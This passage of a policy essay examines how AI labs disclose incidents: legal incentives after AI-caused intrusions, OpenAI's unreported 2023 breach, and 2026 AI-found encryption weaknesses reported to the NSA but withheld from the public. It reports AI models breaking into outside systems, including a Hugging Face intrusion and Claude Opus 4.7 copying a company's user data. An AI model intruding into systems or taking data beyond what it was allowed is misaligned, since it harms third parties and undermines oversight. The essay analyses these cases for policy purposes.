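The weakness of the criminal case should make labs more willing to report a first incident, since an honest account of an accident is unlikely to send anyone to prison. But the report creates evidence for civil suits, and if the same thing happens again, it proves that the lab knew of the danger. The Justice Department offers leniency to companies that report their own crimes, but generally only if they do so before disclosure or an investigation is imminent. Hugging Face had already called the FBI, so OpenAI would have struggled to qualify.

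In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, after he covered up outside hackers' theft of customer data. That theft was a felony, but if a model breaks into a system and no human intended it, there may be no felony to conceal, and a lab that simply says nothing may be breaking no federal criminal law. The lab would be in much greater legal danger if it lied to investigators or destroyed records after a demand to preserve them. The state officials' letter therefore made a cover-up at OpenAI riskier even before anyone had decided whether the intrusion was illegal.

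Keeping a break-in secret also harms its victims. State laws generally require a company that has lost personal data to warn the people affected, but it can't warn them until it learns of the loss. Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a company that didn't notice, so only Anthropic or Irregular could have told the company.

### The breach OpenAI did not report in 2023

OpenAI had itself been hacked early in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in July 2024 that they did not disclose it more widely because no customer data had been stolen and they believed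 the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Without the FBI's help, OpenAI could not easily be sure of the second point. Some employees worried that a state such as China could steal its technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on making future AI systems safe, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to prevent this. OpenAI later fired him for what it called an unrelated leak.

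The public learned of the 2023 breach more than a year after it happened, and of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion eight days after the intrusion ended. New rules explain little of that difference, since California's law would still not cover the 2023 breach. Since December 2023, listed American companies have had to disclose a cyberattack on themselves within four business days of judging it material. That rule would apply to OpenAI if it went ahead with the share sale it has been preparing.

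The more important change is that the lab no longer holds all the evidence. In 2023 OpenAI was the only victim and could keep the matter to itself. A model that attacks another company leaves traces on that company's machines, and the company can call the police without asking the lab. When the victim was a neglected wiki, however, OpenAI's staff again knew for weeks before the public did, and the news again came out through the press.

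## The encryption findings of 2026: reported to the NSA, withheld from the public

When a lab's model finds a weakness in encryption, almost everyone who uses the internet has a stake in the finding, even though the lab has hacked nobody and broken no law. Anthropic and OpenAI separately made such discoveries in 2026 while testing unreleased models, and both told the US government. When officials warned the public in December, they did not name the encryption methods at risk.

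### The attacks that Anthropic published in July

Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. One weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can verify the sender. HAWK is a candidate in a NIST competition for signature schemes that could withstand a future quantum computer large enough to break most of today's public-key cryptography. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. In about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, Mythos cut the work of breaking a small version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer.

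The other attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only when three of them are removed. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but still impractical. The attacker would need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

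Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic still gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and told HAWK's designers in June. It then published both methods in full, with working code for the HAWK attack. The company asked how researchers should react if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems, and thought that academics, companies and governments would have to work out the answer together.

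### From private talks to a public warning

Labs and officials were already discussing encryption in private. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These talks had been going on since the summer, so they may have grown out of the July papers, which Anthropic had discussed with the government before publishing.

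By late November rumours were spreading that AI was about to break encryption. On 30 November Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing papers on lattices, the mathematical grids behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the "post-quantum" standards NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on them. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

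On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a second, calmer notice the same day. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The discoveries were Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the two-sentence statement does not mention any discovery.

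Some readers connected the warning with the wrong research. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked it to the lattice papers, which later turned out to be unrelated. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. On 3 December the *Financial Times* reported the two labs' role, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

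The labs confirmed this two days later in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House circulated their statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A US official told Caputo and colleagues, "People don't need to hoard food."

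The labs and the government still have not said which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work or exactly when the labs found them. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check whether the labs reported their findings "promptly". It is also unclear whether the two labs found the same weakness or different ones.

### Two notices on the same day

The NSA signed and published both official notices of 2 December, but they differ in tone. In its own release, the agency called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The joint notice begins by praising American technology, and much of it is about the partnership between government and industry.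 Its main assessment is that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

The NSA and the public have different needs, which explains much of why only the NSA was told. Classified information may have to stay secret for decades, so a spy who records it in encrypted form today and decrypts it in 2035 can still do harm. Most of what the public encrypts loses its value much sooner, and officials had good reason to avoid a panic about bank accounts.

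The two notices are also compatible if read literally. A threat can be immediate for a few valuable targets, or widespread in several years' time, without being "immediate and widespread". But someone who read only the joint notice would have felt less urgency than someone who read only the NSA's. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

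The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Its chief executive advised most users to take "a measured approach" to upgrading.

The labs' own plans may be a better clue than any of these statements. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that know the findings best, brought forward the upgrade of their systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June gives federal agencies about three years longer, until 2030 or 2031, to upgrade their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). However, the two companies are unusually attractive targets for spies and probably find it easier to replace software than a government department does, so their date does not show how close a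 working attack is.

### What outsiders could work out

Officials revealed part of the secret through their security advice. The NSA told operators of classified systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, could serve as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none had been approved for those systems.

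*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of the conclusions that experts soon began to draw. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography with much shorter keys than RSA. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

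None of this is confirmed. But foreign intelligence services can study the guidance as carefully as Valsorda did, so leaving out the algorithms' names probably hid more from ordinary system owners than from those services. Even if the services worked out which curve to attack, they would still be far from knowing how to attack it, and nothing in the guidance appears to help with that.

### The request to pause

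VandeHei reported on 6 December that the labs' progress had "spooked" the NSA and that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption.

The fear of theft is reasonable because a thief who stole a lab's partial progress toward an attack would have less work left to do. The labs are also responsible for their own security, so officials who doubt it can't just move the research somewhere safer. A pause would limit how much there is to steal, but it would not protect the models. A thief who stole the weights of a model that had found a weakness could use it to work on the same problem. The labs say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. If these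 measures work, they address both kinds of theft.

Barrett notes that the NSA has disputed the report. But VandeHei attributes the request to the administration as a whole, so another office, rather than the NSA, may have asked the labs to stop.

In their joint statement, the labs defended this kind of testing as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as resistance to restricting American labs' research. Yet the labs also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They seem to want to keep the right to do this research while making it harder for most people to do it with their models.

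A request to pause gives labs another reason not to tell the government about their findings. That reason may be weak here, since a lab can't sell broken encryption. It would be stronger if officials asked a lab to pause mathematical research that also improved its products.

### Which findings get published

Neither the labs nor the government has published a rule for deciding which discoveries to withhold. Any such rule would have to account for how the three sets of findings were handled.

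| Findings | What they weaken | Danger, according to the labs or officials | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK and AES, July | A candidate signature scheme and a shortened cipher | None to systems in use | Full methods |
| Lattices, 30 November | Confidence in two new post-quantum standards | No practical attack | The research papers |
| Undisclosed findings, announced 2 December | Some cryptography in use | Not immediate and widespread | A warning, without algorithms or methods |

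Neither of two possible rules explains which findings the labs withheld. If the rule were to withhold anything that concerns cryptography people rely on, Anthropic would not have published the lattice papers, which concern standards that the government is urging everyone to adopt. It published them after showing them to officials and outside cryptographers. A rule of withholding only what creates an immediate danger doesn't fit either, because the labs say that the undisclosed findings create none.

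A third rule, which fits all three cases, is to withhold a finding if someone could plausibly turn it into a working attack before defenders have replaced the system. Nobody uses HAWK, the AES attack is far from practical, and the lattice attack would require an enormous quantum computer. The labs reportedly think the undisclosed work could lead to a real attack given enough computing power.

This rule seems sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast attackers will progress, and only the labs and a few officials have the information to make one. The rule also needs an end date. Researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. Encryption has no single owner who can issue a repair, and some equipment will never be upgraded, so waiting until everyone is safe could mean never publishing.

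### Time for defenders

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to show what secrecy can achieve. Some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years needed to upgrade the system, is greater than the number of years until an attack works. For example, a hospital that must keep its records private for ten years and needs four years to upgrade is safe only if an attack is at least 14 years away.

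Withholding the method may increase z, since rivals have to discover it for themselves. Warning people that a weakness exists gets them to finish upgrading sooner. The two measures therefore work well together, and the policy adopted on 2 December combined them reasonably.

The earlier silence is harder to justify. If the labs reported a definite weakness by the end of the summer, at least ten weeks passed before the warning. In that time, organisations bought equipment they may now have to replace, and spies could record more traffic. New purchases for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, 30 days after the warning, but most companies face no such rule. Officials may have needed the time to check the findings, and the summer talks may have been about the labs' general progress rather than a finished result.

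The pause is a separate question. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or a handful of labs. The labs cite this argument in their joint statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is strong because two labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and others could do the same.

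Still, a pause can be useful even if it only delays adversaries. If the American labs are well ahead and badly protected, stopping their work might delay a Chinese attack by months, and many organisations could upgrade in that time. But if Chinese researchers are close behind, a pause would achieve little and would leave American officials less able to estimate z. Better security around the research would reduce the risk of theft without making z harder to estimate, so it seems the better policy, provided the labs can deliver it.

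### Knowledge in few hands

Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, is more concerned about who knows about the findings. Soghoian says the experts who have seen them are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms and expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. The most useful technical advice came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because of its history of weakening encryption.

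A small group can also make mistakes that a larger one would catch. Mythos took a week to find its attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic admitted in July that it was reaching the limits of its knowledge of the subject. The NSA's mathematicians can help, but outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment of no immediate threat understates or overstates the danger.

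Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret so that it could exploit them. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is some evidence that the NSA did not know. But the British centre is part of GCHQ, which long hid its own work on public-key cryptography, and the NSA is unlikely to have volunteered such a secret in a briefing.

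The labs and the government could ease some of these worries by letting the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers, examine the undisclosed findings and publish a judgement of how serious they are without revealing the methods. Anthropic showed the group the lattice papers before releasing them, and the group then published its own assessment.
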